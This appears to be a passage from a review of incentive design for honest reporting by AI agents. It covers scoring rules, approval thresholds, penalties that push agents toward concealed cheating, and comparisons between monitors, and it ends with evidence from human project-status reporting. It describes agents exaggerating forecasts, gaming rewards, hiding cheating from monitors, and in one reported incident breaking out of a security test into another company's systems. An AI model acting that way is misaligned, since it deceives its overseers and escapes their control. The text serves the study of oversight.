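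Suppose a user can finish a migration by method A or method B. She asks an agent for each method's chance of success, uses the one with the higher reported chance, and rewards the agent with 1 minus the Brier penalty on that method's forecast. The agent believes that A has a 0.6 chance of success and B has a 0.1 chance. If it reports these beliefs, she uses A and the agent's expected reward is 0.76. If it reports 0 for A and 0.1 for B, she uses B and its expected reward rises to 0.91, because B's outcome is easier to predict. Rewarding accuracy therefore gives the agent an incentive to steer her to the method it expects to fail.

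Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010 and showed that a score cannot stay strictly proper when a rule always picks a single action from the forecasts. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give an example with several forecasters, each rewarded for improving on the previous forecast. A manager is choosing between two developers. The current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert who thinks A's chance is really 70% and agrees about B earns nothing by reporting honestly, because the manager will hire B and never learn whether A would have finished on time. He can earn more by understating B's chance until the manager hires A.

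The engineer can fix this by leaving some chance of every action, whatever the report says, and dividing the score by the chance of the action she took. Suppose she uses the method with the better forecast nine times in ten and the other method one time in ten. When she uses the less likely method, she divides the score by 0.1, which multiplies it by ten. Together, the rare trials then count as much as the common ones, and the agent's average reward is the same as if she had tried both methods and scored both forecasts.

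| Agent's report | Average reward if she always uses the better forecast | Average reward if she randomises and reweights |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 0.6, B 0.1 | 0.76 | 1.67 |
| Dishonest: A 0, B 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.31 |

Honesty is now the better strategy, but one time in ten the engineer uses a method that she has good reason to think will fail, which lowers her average success rate from 0.6 to 0.55. If she runs these trials less often, she must multiply the scores by more. At one trial in a thousand, she must be ready to give a thousand times the ordinary reward. Chen and colleagues prove that the largest reward that may be required grows without limit as the chance of any action approaches zero. For the same reason, Levitt and Snyder's random audits need larger prizes as they become rarer.

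A later paper, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), proves that this randomness is necessary when there are several forecasters. If some report rules out an action completely, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same score from any forecast, so no scoring rule can induce both to reveal their beliefs. There are exceptions with a single expert, but they are so rare that the authors doubt they would be useful in practice. They compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if any question might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

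To meet the condition, an overseer of AI agents must sometimes let a task run after an alarming report and sometimes take one over after a reassuring report. She must also follow through after reading the report, which is the commitment problem again. Randomising isn't enough if the agent wants to keep its task. The experts in these papers don't care which action the decision maker takes, but an agent that does care can still raise its chance of keeping the task by sounding more confident, so the overseer would also need Boutilier's deduction.

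Chen and colleagues also describe how to avoid the random trials by asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast for every action. The engineer could give the agent 1 point for a success and subtract the Brier penalty. An honest agent that recommends a method with chance *p* of success then has an average score of *p*², which is 0.36 for method A and 0.01 for method B. The agent therefore recommends A and truthfully reports 0.6, and the engineer can follow the advice every time. However, she learns nothing reliable about B. The scheme also depends on the agent having no other stake in her choice, and it takes advice from only one expert.

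### A bar that allows for exaggeration

Many overseers can't adjust an agent's reward because a developer has already trained it. They can decide only whether the agent may proceed. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) analyse this case in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*. They keep Boutilier's two payoffs but take the score as given, and the overseer chooses only an approval rule, which determines whether the agent may act based on its report.

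The agent privately knows *p*, the chance that the action it wants to take will succeed. It reports *r*, and the overseer approves with probability *q*(*r*). Under the Brier score, the agent chooses *r* to maximise

γ*q*(*r*) − β(*r* − *p*)².

Here γ is the value of approval to the agent and β is the weight it gives to accuracy. Only the ratio γ/β matters, and Lovén and Tarkoma call it the agent's "price of approval". Its square root is the furthest the agent will move its report from the truth to turn a certain refusal into a certain approval.

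Suppose success is worth 10 to the overseer, failure is worth 0, and doing the task herself is worth 6. She breaks even by delegating when the agent's chance of success is 0.6. Suppose also that approval is worth 0.04 to the agent, so it will overstate its chance of success by up to 0.2.

The overseer wants to approve only agents with a true chance of at least 0.6. She can do this by approving only reports of 0.8 or more, because agents with a lower true chance don't find it worthwhile to report that high. If she set the bar at 0.6, everyone with a true chance of 0.4 or more would get through, since an agent at 0.4 can report 0.6 for a penalty of exactly 0.04.

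| True chance | With a bar at 0.6 | With a bar at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | reports 0.35, refused | reports 0.35, refused |
| 0.5 | reports 0.6, approved | reports 0.5, refused |
| 0.7 | reports 0.7, approved | reports 0.8, approved |
| 0.9 | reports 0.9, approved | reports 0.9, approved |

If every true chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the overseer averages 6.6 per task with the lower bar and 6.8 with the higher one, which is also what she would average if she could read the agents' beliefs directly. Every agent with a true chance between 0.6 and 0.8 still exaggerates under the higher bar, by reporting exactly 0.8, but this no longer harms her decision.

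Lovén and Tarkoma call the higher bar the reserve. It is the report at which an agent at the break-even point would lose as much in accuracy score as it would gain from approval. They prove that approving every report at or above the reserve sorts agents perfectly under any strictly proper score, even if the overseer doesn't know how common good and bad agents are. She does need to know which score the agent faces, because the reserve depends on it. With the same two numbers but a logarithmic score, the reserve is about 0.731 instead of 0.8.

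### Why the best rule invites exaggeration

An overseer could try to keep the reports numerically informative by approving each one with a probability equal to the number reported. Each agent then exaggerates by 0.02, except at the very top of the scale, where there is no room, and she can subtract this to recover the true chance. But she will approve an agent with a true chance of 0.3 almost a third of the time and refuse one with a true chance of 0.9 about one time in twelve.

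Any affine rule, meaning one that follows a straight line across the whole scale, has this defect. The overseer wants to refuse every agent below 0.6 and approve every agent above it, and a line that moves every report by the same amount can't produce that jump. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best rule is therefore never affine. The proof applies only if the agent values approval no more than the accuracy an agent at the break-even point would lose by claiming certainty. In the example, that limit is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, well above approval's value of 0.04.

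An approval rule of any other shape gives some agents a reason to misreport. Boutilier, Othman and Sandholm, and Chen and colleagues had already shown that tying a decision to a report can weaken the incentive to report honestly. Lovén and Tarkoma add that an overseer who designs the approval rule only for her own benefit will choose one that weakens this incentive. In their model, the only rules that keep every agent honest ignore the report, so they can't distinguish between agents.

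Under Boutilier's remedy, the approver would deduct 0.04 from the agent's score for each approval. She could then return the approval threshold to 0.6 and get honest reports, but she would approve exactly the same agents as before. Whether the deduction is worthwhile therefore depends on who else uses the reports. If a report is used only for a permission check and then discarded, inflating it does no harm. But a scheduler or second agent that plans around a report of 0.8 may be relying on a task with a 0.6 chance of success. It cannot recover the true figure, because agents with different chances have all reported 0.8.

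The overseer's commitment problem is milder here than in Levitt and Snyder's model. Every agent that reports 0.8 has a true chance of at least 0.6, so she is willing to approve it when the time comes, and to refuse any agent that reports less than 0.6. But the bar's position still depends on her announcing it first.

If approval is worth too much to agents, no approval threshold sorts them correctly. When it is worth 0.25, an agent with a true chance of 0.5 would claim certainty to get it. To sort agents correctly, the overseer must then approve only reports of 1, and only 64% of the time (0.16 divided by 0.25). This makes approval just unlikely enough to keep agents below 0.6 from claiming certainty, but good agents lose their task in the other 36% of cases.

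### How steeply approval must rise

A sharp bar can look arbitrary, since a report of 0.79 fails and one of 0.80 passes. An overseer may prefer to raise the probability of approval gradually, for example from 0 at a report of 0.6 to 1 at a report of 0.8. Between those reports, the probability rises at a rate of 5, so an extra 0.1 in the report adds 0.5.

Under this rule, an agent gains from exaggerating by 0.1 but not by more, because any further exaggeration loses more from inaccuracy than it gains from approval. An agent with a true chance of 0.62 reports 0.72 and is approved 60% of the time, though the overseer would always want to approve it. An agent with a true chance of 0.58 reports 0.68 and is approved 40% of the time, though the overseer would never want to approve it. Exaggerating stops being worthwhile only when the true chance is below 0.55.

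Lovén and Tarkoma calculate how steep the approval rule has to be. In the Brier case, the critical slope is 2 divided by the distance from the break-even point to the reserve, here 2/0.2 = 10. An overseer whose chance of approving rises steadily from zero at 0.7 to certainty at 0.8 therefore sorts agents as well as one with a sharp bar. An agent just above 0.6 does best to report 0.8, and one just below 0.6 does best to report its true value. Any gentler rule sorts some agents wrongly. So does any rule that levels off smoothly at the top, because agents near the reserve can then report slightly less than the reserve, which makes their reports a little more accurate and barely lowers their chance of approval.

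These mistakes can do little harm. Just below the critical slope, the loss grows roughly with the cube of the shortfall. Even at half the critical slope, the overseer in the example averages about 6.79 per task, compared with 6.8 for a perfect rule. The sharp bar at 0.6, which is in the wrong place, lowers her average to 6.6, a loss sixteen times as large.

### What the overseer has to know

To set the bar correctly, she has to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If that ratio is 0.09 rather than 0.04, her bar of 0.8 lets through agents with a true chance as low as 0.5. If it is 0.01, the same bar rejects good agents whose true chance is between 0.6 and 0.7. An agent whose training never rewarded accuracy will report whatever gets approval, so no bar can separate the good agents of this kind from the bad ones. Developers can lower the ratio by giving accuracy more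 weight in training, but they have to quadruple that weight to halve the exaggeration. Lovén and Tarkoma derived these results mathematically and did not measure the ratio for any real agent.

The report in the model is a single number about one yes-or-no outcome. A real status report covers several things, mostly in words, and can omit some of them, but an agent in the model can only distort its number. An overseer may find nothing in the agent's log that contradicts a claimed chance of 0.8, so to detect exaggeration she has to compare many forecasts with their outcomes. Halving the exaggeration quadruples the number of forecasts she needs.

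Repeated dealings may help. If an overseer can withdraw an agent's autonomy when she catches it exaggerating, approval today is worth less to a dishonest agent, especially one that values the future highly. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest this but do not work out how the repeated game would end. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, develops a general theory of relationships in which an agent's reports and actions today affect its permissions tomorrow. In this theory, an agent can misreport and then change its hidden behaviour to suit the lie, so the overseer has to deter the two together. Evidence that rules out some false claims makes this easier. Better monitoring widens the overseer's options, but disclosing everything it finds isn't always best for her. In one of Tian's worked cases, the limits on autonomy that arise from the agent's initial private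 information fade over time, because that information becomes a poorer guide to the agent's present state. Tian takes this as a reason to grant autonomy in stages.

An overseer can use other agents' reports as a check. If many agents report at once and all their reports shift equally, she cannot distinguish the shift from good news. But she can detect exaggeration from the cluster of reports at exactly 0.8, because honest agents with varied chances would not produce it. Lovén and Tarkoma note that this test needs agents with independent information and an overseer who knows what honest reports would look like. Detecting the exaggeration also changes nothing unless she attaches a consequence to it. She can also score two forecasters against each other, so that one gains only what the other loses. If both have the same information, neither has a reason to steer her towards the action that is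 easier to forecast. In Tian's model, agents also affect one another by competing for future work, so adding peers can create new motives as well as new evidence.

Under all these schemes, someone has to establish what happened. Lovén and Tarkoma's model penalizes the agent for inaccuracy even when the overseer refuses approval, so the overseer has to find out how the refused action would have turned out. She can only sometimes learn this by running a copy of the agent in isolation, as with a cancelled task.

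Judging the outcome correctly matters just as much. Suppose a reviewer approves any migration that passes its tests. The reviewer therefore approves 90% of migrations like this one, although only 40% preserve every invoice. If the Brier score is calculated from the reviewer's verdict, an agent that knows all this gets its best expected score by reporting 0.9. The score is still proper, but it now rewards an honest forecast of the reviewer's verdict instead of whether the migration preserves every invoice.

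Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They consider questions whose answers the evaluator can't observe directly but an AI agent may know or be able to infer. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent thinks most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible under all conditions will give the answers the evaluator would endorse, and will therefore be dishonest. An overseer could remove this particular mistake by waiting to score the report until she has counted the missing invoices.

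Perfect feedback during training does not remove the risk. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, an honest agent and one that imitates the evaluator earn the same rewards until that situation arises, so a training method based only on behaviour may produce either. Friedl and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to produce the imitator, and their theorem does not rule out methods that can distinguish the two by other means. They suggest basing feedback on interpretability research, which studies what a model represents internally, so that training does not rely only on the agent's reports.

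## Learning models in which penalties favour concealment

In the economic and scoring models, contractors and forecasters compare what each report would earn them. Over many rounds of training, an AI model comes to behave as if it had made the same comparison, even if it never did, because training strengthens whichever behaviour earned more reward. However, training can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models never learn some ways of cheating that would increase their reward, because they never happen to try them.

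Hochberg uses this idea to ask what happens when a developer catches an agent cheating and starts to penalise it. The penalty makes detected cheating less rewarding but does not change the reward for undetected cheating. The agent may therefore stop cheating, or it may cheat in ways the monitor detects less often. Hochberg compares the second outcome to microbes becoming resistant to a drug.

### Four actions and their payoffs

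In the model, an agent trains on a series of tasks, some of which have no honest solution. The agent can't always tell which these are, and *w* is the probability it gives to a task being unsolvable. Hochberg assumes that training has made this belief accurate, so that a share *w* of the tasks that look alike to the agent really are unsolvable. On each task the agent does one of four things:

- It works honestly, which costs *e* and earns 1 if the task is solvable. On an unsolvable task it gives up, at no cost and for no reward.
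- It cheats openly, at a cost of *k*.
- It cheats in a concealed way, at a further cost of *c*. Concealed cheating here means any cheating that the monitor detects less often, whatever the reason.
- It reports that the task cannot be solved.

The monitor detects open cheating with probability *D* and concealed cheating with a lower probability *d*. The worked example uses *D* = 0.9, *d* = 0.3, *c* = *k* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.3. These values, like Hochberg's, are illustrative. The experiments Hochberg surveys did not measure such costs or detection rates, and nobody has yet tested how well the model fits the training of language models.

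The developer can respond to cheating in three ways. She can withhold the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, she can change the tasks so that cheating never earns anything, or she can keep the penalty and also pay *r* for a report that a task is unsolvable. In the last case she audits a share σ of the reports and pays nothing for any that turn out to be false. The table gives the average payoff of each action, with *r* set at 0.8:

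| Action | No response | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for cheating | Penalty and reward for reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*) = 0.7(1 − *w*) | 0.7(1 − *w*) | 0.7(1 − *w*) | 0.7(1 − *w*) |
| Open cheating | 1 − *k* = 0.95 | 1 − *D* − *k* = 0.05 | −*k* = −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − *c* − *k* = 0.9 | 1 − *d* − *c* − *k* = 0.6 | −*c* − *k* = −0.1 | 0.6 |
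| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | *r*[1 − σ(1 − *w*)] = 0.8[1 − σ(1 − *w*)] |

If the developer does nothing, open cheating pays best on every task. Concealing it would cost 0.05 and save nothing.

### What a penalty changes

Once the developer penalises detected cheating, concealed cheating pays more than open cheating if

*D* − *d* > *c*. (Condition 1)

In words, concealment has to avoid more in penalties than it costs. Here it avoids 0.6 and costs 0.05. The penalty can still remove cheating from unsolvable tasks, but only if concealed cheating pays less than giving up, which requires

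*d* > 1 − *c* − *k*. (Condition 2)

The monitor would have to detect more than 90% of concealed cheating, but it detects 30%. When cheating and concealing it take little effort, only a nearly perfect monitor meets this condition.

On tasks that may be solvable, honest work competes with concealed cheating. Write *u* for the payoff of concealed cheating, here 0.6. The agent conceals if

*w* > 1 − *u* / (1 − *e*), (Condition 3)

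which comes to one seventh, or about 14%. If the agent is more than 86% sure that it can solve a task, the penalty makes it work honestly, as the developer intended. On every other task, the penalty replaces open cheating with concealed cheating. An agent that always knows which tasks it can solve will conceal only on the unsolvable ones, but an agent that cannot tell them apart will treat all tasks alike. If more than one in seven is unsolvable, it will conceal on all of them.

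Enforcing the penalty inconsistently makes the problem worse. If the developer penalises only half of the cheating that her monitor detects, concealed cheating earns 0.75. Honest work earns only 0.7 even on a task the agent is certain to solve, so concealed cheating becomes the most rewarding choice on every task.

She could add a fine to the lost reward. In the example, a fine of more than twice the reward makes concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks worse for the agent than giving up. But monitors also flag honest episodes, so an agent that gives up honestly is sometimes fined too. If the monitor flags 20% of honest episodes, the fine must exceed six times the reward. If it flags 30% of them, as often as it flags concealed cheating, no fine is large enough. Fines also reduce the return from open cheating more than the return from concealed cheating, so a fine too small to stop concealed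 cheating increases the incentive to conceal.

Hochberg holds the detection rates fixed, but an overseer who has raised the fine may then check less often. Economists study this in inspection games, where checking uses resources and the inspector chooses how often to check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies such a game to one AI system auditing another and finds the known "paradox of penalties", in which a larger penalty lowers the rate of audits, while the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. In laboratory experiments with people, higher punishments also reduced inspection, but offenders responded to the punishments more than this theory predicts.

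Better detection helps more reliably. Three monitors that each detect 30% of concealed cheating, independently of one another, together detect about 66%. The expected reward for concealed cheating then falls to 0.24, and the agent works honestly unless it puts the chance that a task is unsolvable above 65%. Seven such monitors would satisfy condition 2. But if all the monitors miss the same cases, and those cases are more than a tenth of concealed cheating, the agent still gains from concealment no matter how many monitors the developer adds. Hochberg therefore recommends monitors that use different evidence and differ from the model they oversee.

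### Removing the reward for cheating

If cheating earns no reward, whether or not it is detected, concealing it gains nothing. In the example, open cheating loses 0.05 and concealed cheating loses 0.1, so honest work scores highest on solvable tasks and giving up scores highest on the rest. A developer could get this result by fixing the flaw that rewarded cheating and removing unsolvable tasks.

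*Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes training tasks built on this principle. The reward depends on records that the agent cannot write, because an agent rewarded on the basis of its own report may get credit for a check that never ran. Each task includes two honest solutions, which must score 1, and a set of known cheats, which must score 0. When someone finds a new way to cheat, the developers add it as a test case and issue a new version of the task.

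Such repairs fix only the flaws that somebody has found. As Hochberg points out, developers tend to repair what their monitors reveal, so repairs can leave undetected cheating as the only kind that is still rewarded. Cheating also declines slowly when an attempt loses the agent little, because a loss of only 0.05 is a weak signal to stop. If honest reports earn no reward, repairs remove a reason to pretend that an impossible task can be done, but they give the agent no reason to tell the developer that it is impossible.

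### Paying for reports and auditing them

Rewarding honest reports gives an agent a better option on tasks it doubts it can solve. OpenAI adopted a version of this after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, largely to look for answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI is now making wider use of graders that give a model credit when it recognises that a task is broken, asks what was meant or stops without doing harm.

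In Hochberg's model, reporting beats concealed cheating if

*r*[1 − σ(1 − *w*)] > *u*. (Condition 4)

The left side is the agent's expected reward from a report, since it gets *r* unless the task was solvable and the developer audits the report. This can't exceed *r*, so *r* has to be more than 0.6 here. Levitt and Snyder's intermediate wage for an admitted failure had to match the value of a gamble on honest success. Here the reward for a report has to be worth more than successful cheating, so it may have to be close to the reward for finishing the task.

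A reward this large tempts the agent to call solvable tasks impossible. Without audits, a report would always earn 0.8, more than honest work ever does. Honest work and reporting become equally rewarding at an audit rate of (*r* − *u*) / [*r*(1 − *w*₁)], where *w*₁ is the one-seventh threshold from condition 3. In the example this is 0.2 / 0.686, or about 29%.

| Share of reports audited | Works honestly when *w* is | Conceals cheating when *w* is | Reports when *w* is |
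|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | – | any value |
| 20% | below 7% | – | above 7% |
| 29% | below 14% | – | above 14% |
| 50% | below 14% | 14% to 50% | above 50% |
| 100% | below 14% | 14% to 75% | above 75% |

If the developer audits too few reports, the agent hands back tasks it could almost certainly have done. Auditing too many makes it conceal cheating again, because the penalty is the same for an honest mistake as for a lie. If the developer audits every report, an agent that thinks a task is 40% likely to be unsolvable expects a payoff of 0.32 from reporting it and 0.6 from concealed cheating. A developer who responds to suspicious reports by checking all of them would stop the agent from making tentative ones, as the engineer in the billing example did by taking over every time.

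Even at the matching rate, the agent reports some solvable tasks as unsolvable. The payoffs in Hochberg's simulations put the matching rate at 14%. At that rate, the agent reports every task it thinks is more than 14% likely to be unsolvable, and most tasks near that threshold are solvable. Agents with a fairly clear cue to solvability reported 6% of solvable tasks as unsolvable. This rose to 43% and then 87% as the cue became blurrier, and agents with no cue reported every task as unsolvable. Almost no concealed cheating remained in any of these runs, but an overseer may not consider it a success if the agent declines all its work.

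The matching rate also depends on *d*, which the developer cannot learn from her monitor's flags because they leave out whatever the monitor missed. Suppose she sets the audit rate at 29%, but the monitor actually detects only 25% of concealed cheating. Concealment then earns 0.65, and it returns on tasks that the agent thinks are between 7% and 36% likely to be unsolvable. If she had instead chosen a reward of 0.65 for reporting, which seemed to require auditing only 9% of reports, reporting would never earn more than concealment on tasks of uncertain solvability. A higher reward with more audits therefore leaves more room for error in her estimate of *d*.

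Hochberg assumes that audits are never wrong. An auditor can show that a report was false by finding a solution, but failing to find one doesn't show that the report was true. Audits are easiest when the developer already has a solution, which is often the case for training tasks but rarely for tasks in deployment.

### Whether training reaches the best-paid action

The four conditions identify the action that pays best, but training may take a long time to reach it, or may stop short. Hochberg describes training with the replicator equation, which biologists use for natural selection. The rate at which an action's frequency grows is proportional to its current frequency multiplied by the difference between its payoff and the average payoff:

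d*y*/d*t* = *sλy*(*u* − *ū*).

Here *y* is the action's frequency, *u* is its payoff, *ū* is the average payoff, *s* is the learning rate, and λ is the share of tasks to which the equation applies.

Suppose open cheating is a hundred times as common as concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks when the penalty begins. With *sλ* set to 1, the two become equally common after ln(100) / 0.55, or about 8.4 units of training time. If open cheating starts out a thousand times as common, this takes about 12.6 units. In the meantime, the monitor flags less and less cheating, so the penalty appears to the developer to be working.

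Actual training methods follow this equation only roughly. Many adjust a set of scores and turn them into probabilities with a function called softmax. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows mathematically that ordinary gradient ascent on such scores resembles the replicator equation but has an extra factor equal to the action's own probability. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) also describes this difference. Because of the extra factor, the agent learns slowly about rare actions, especially when one action dominates and the payoffs then change, as they do when a new penalty is introduced.

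Hochberg checked the predictions by training a small neural network with this kind of method. Concealed cheating took over after a median of 250 updates when it began at a frequency of 1%, and after a median of 18,450 when it began at 0.1%. In 7 of the 20 runs at the lower frequency, it had not taken over by the end of training. When 30% of tasks were unsolvable and the network could not distinguish them from the others, it first became honest on every task. Concealed cheating, by then rare, later spread to all of them, so a developer who stopped checking during the honest phase would have believed the problem was solved.

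The reward for reports often failed in these simulations. When the developer introduced the reward and the penalty together, 50 of 100 runs were still concealing after 8,000 updates, even though the payoffs should have made reports win out on unsolvable tasks. All 50 runs trained with Adam, a widely used training algorithm, were also still concealing. When separate networks handled solvable and unsolvable tasks, only 4 of 100 runs failed. Hochberg suggests that what the network learned on solvable tasks affected its behaviour on unsolvable ones. Solvable tasks made up 70% of its training, and reports on them are false and earn less reward than honest work, so training on them may have made the network less inclined to report anything. By the time reporting could have been worthwhile on unsolvable tasks, the network was already concealing its cheating there and hardly ever tried a report.

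Introducing the reward for reports first and the penalty later solved this problem in 98 of 100 runs. Forcing the network to keep trying every action did not reliably solve it. With a bonus for varied behaviour, the network came to favour reporting in all ten runs, but it still concealed cheating on 14–21% of solvable tasks.

Bottman and Oblomkov found similar effects of spillover and timing in small language models, which makes Hochberg's explanation more believable. In their experiments, the verdict "buggy" needed proof and "correct" did not. When rewards slightly favoured honesty, training on correct and buggy programs together reduced the share of buggy programs that one model called buggy to 26% within ten steps. Training on buggy programs alone left it at 92%, though the model soon called every correct program buggy as well. In a logic task with the same structure, three runs rewarded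 only proven answers at first, then switched to less generous rewards. They stayed at least 67% honest, while runs that had the less generous rewards from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. Honesty in that task also depended on real checks. When honest verdicts were rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start, honesty collapsed in all nine runs below the threshold, whereas it survived in five of the nine matching runs with a checker.

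### Comparing two monitors

If a monitor helps to set the reward, its flags alone cannot show whether the penalty worked. Suppose that 30% of tasks are unsolvable and the agent knows which. Before the penalty, it cheats openly on every task, and the monitor flags 90% of episodes. Afterwards, it works honestly on the solvable tasks and conceals its cheating on the others, and the monitor flags 9%. Flagged episodes have fallen by nine tenths but cheating has fallen by only seven tenths, and the monitor now misses most of the remaining cheating, compared with a tenth before the penalty.

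Hochberg proposes comparing this monitor with an independent one that the developer doesn't use to train the model or choose among its versions. If the independent monitor detects concealed cheating with a higher probability *d*′, and κ is the share of episodes that contain such cheating, the two monitors' flag rates will differ by (*d*′ − *d*)κ. With a *d*′ of 0.7, the independent monitor flags 21% of episodes, 12 percentage points more than the first monitor. If the penalty had removed all cheating, the gap would be zero. By Hochberg's formula, auditing about 75 episodes would give an 80% chance of detecting this gap. If only 3% of episodes contained concealed cheating, it would take about 750 episodes to have the same chance of detecting the resulting gap.

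The gap between the two monitors is evidence of concealment only if they detect open cheating equally often and raise false alarms equally often. Otherwise they will disagree even when no agent conceals anything. The independent monitor must also be better at detecting concealed cheating, because if the same methods evade both monitors, they will agree while cheating continues. An agent that recognises when it is being examined can also make the comparison unreliable. Even a real gap doesn't show that the penalty caused the concealment, because concealment can arise without any monitor.

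A blog post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, also argues for keeping a detector out of training. Suppose that half of all candidate models are honest, and that honest models pass a test 90% of the time and dishonest ones 30%. A developer who trains fresh candidates until one passes ends up with an honest model three times in four. If she rewards a model for passing, she changes how often dishonest models pass, and she no longer knows how likely a passing model is to be honest. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to such a sharp distinction because ordinary training rewards already contain many rough measures of good behaviour. Some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful kept out of it, and the developer's choice determines what she can still measure afterwards. Hochberg's comparison requires keeping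 at least one good measure out of training.

### When higher penalties went with fewer failures

The most direct evidence on penalties in Hochberg's paper does not show that they increase concealment. He reanalysed 266 training runs, released by other researchers, of two language models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. The training rewarded the models for code that passed one visible test, while further tests stayed hidden. It also penalised them based on the output of a probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Hochberg measured the share of programs that passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test. A large share can indicate cheating, but ordinary errors also cause such failures.

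Gaps of more than 30 percentage points became rarer as the penalty rose:

| Penalty | Runs with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|
| None (a separate set of runs) | 21 of 29 |
| 1 | 46 of 86 |
| 3 | 31 of 90 |
| 10 | 13 of 90 |

Hochberg also compared pairs of runs that differed only in the size of the penalty. The share of programs that passed every test was at least five points higher under the larger penalty in 61 of the 176 pairs, and at least five points lower in 18. So the smaller gaps did not come merely from models failing the visible test more often.

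This result is consistent with the model, which predicts that penalties restore honest work on tasks the agent expects to solve, since these programming exercises presumably had honest solutions. But the runs cannot confirm the model. The penalty applied from the start of training, not after someone had detected a problem, and the agents could not earn a reward by reporting that a task was impossible. Also, nobody recorded how likely the agents thought they were to succeed. Experiments with lie detectors agree with the model in one respect, because training produced honesty when the detector was accurate and evasion when it was poor.

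A low probe score was still a poor guide to honest work. Of the 266 runs, 119 ended with a score of 0.1 or less, and 75 of those had gaps above 10 points. The researchers who ran the training had also fed each trained model's output to the original model and scored it there with the same probe. When Hochberg required this second score to be low as well, 67 runs remained, and 33 of them still had gaps above 10 points. All 33 had only weakly restrained the model from drifting away from its original behaviour. Of these 67 runs, 27 had used stronger restraint, and none of those had a gap that large.

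## Evidence from human organisations

The models in the last three sections predict what reporters will do if they respond to payoffs, and evidence from people can test those predictions. Since the late 1990s, researchers have studied managers who have to tell an executive that a software project is in trouble. For decades, aviation has also had reporting systems that protect reporters from punishment. Much of the evidence comes from surveys, interviews and imagined scenarios, so it is better for identifying what discourages candour than for measuring how strong each effect is.

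### Project managers and their executives

Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009) surveyed 561 project managers and examined five features of the relationship between a manager and the executive who received the reports. Three directly influenced biased reporting: the executive's power, the manager's trust in the executive, and the quality of the executive's communication. The other two, the executive's familiarity with software development and whether both worked for the same organisation, had only indirect effects. Optimistic bias, which makes a project look healthier than it is, lowered the quality of reports, while pessimistic bias had no significant effect on it. Higher-quality reports were associated with better project performance.

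In these studies, power is largely the ability to affect someone's career. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), in which Keil, Smith, Iacovou and Thompson draw on 14 of their own studies, says that managers were more likely to slant their reports when an executive could affect their future prospects. They were also less willing to tell the truth about a project that a senior manager had repeatedly championed.

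A survey at one point in time can't establish which came first. A manager whose project failed may, in hindsight, judge the executive untrustworthy and the reports poor. *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Smith and Thompson, 2005) surveyed both senders and receivers of status reports, and both groups linked better reports to better outcomes. Excuses by senders therefore can't fully explain the link, although receivers may also judge a report by how the project ended.

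*Effect of Senior Managers' Characteristics on Project Manager's Reporting Tendencies* (Jang and Oh, 2012) adapted the 2009 survey for 257 project managers in South Korea. Project managers with powerful superiors again tended to report more optimistically. But this time pessimistic reporting was associated with lower report quality and worse performance, while optimistic reporting had no significant effect on performance. The two surveys therefore differ on the harm that optimistic reporting does.

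Managers' own explanations bear more directly on intervention. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, asked managers why they biased their reports. According to Jang and Oh's summary of the answers, some managers hid trouble because they feared that a superior would send someone to watch the project. Others did not want to disappoint anyone or believed they would solve the problem in time. Those who exaggerated trouble mostly wanted spare resources. Some of them also wanted to lower expectations, much as an AI agent might hide good news to avoid a harder target.

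### How often reports are biased

Papers on status reporting repeatedly state that 60% of status reports are biased and that optimistic bias is about twice as common as pessimistic bias, but they cite different evidence for this estimate. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* attributes it to a review of 56 managers' records, while Jang and Oh attribute it to an experiment with 561 managers, apparently confusing it with the 2009 survey. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest description. It traces the estimate to work by Snow and Keil that began with a simulation model, which used the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. The estimate applies only to high-risk projects, and nobody arrived at it by checking a large number of reports against the facts.

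*Supporting organizational adaptation through successful strategic and operational project portfolio management* (Kaufmann, 2022) analysed 46,474 monthly reports on 1,229 projects between 2006 and 2016, all from one international company that builds complex machinery to order. Each report rated the project green, amber or red. Kaufmann used the project's size, age, division, profit margin and recorded risks to predict the colour an average manager would have reported, then compared this prediction with the colour actually reported.

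| Evidence | Optimistic | Unbiased or as predicted | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and colleagues, high-risk software projects (estimate) | about 40% | about 40% | about 20% |
| Kaufmann, machinery projects at one company | 13% | 68% | 18% |

The two rows measure different things. Kaufmann judges each manager's reports against what other managers report, so if every manager in the company hid the same amount of trouble, the method would count none of them as optimistic. It would also count a manager as optimistic if their report reflected reassuring information that was missing from the database.

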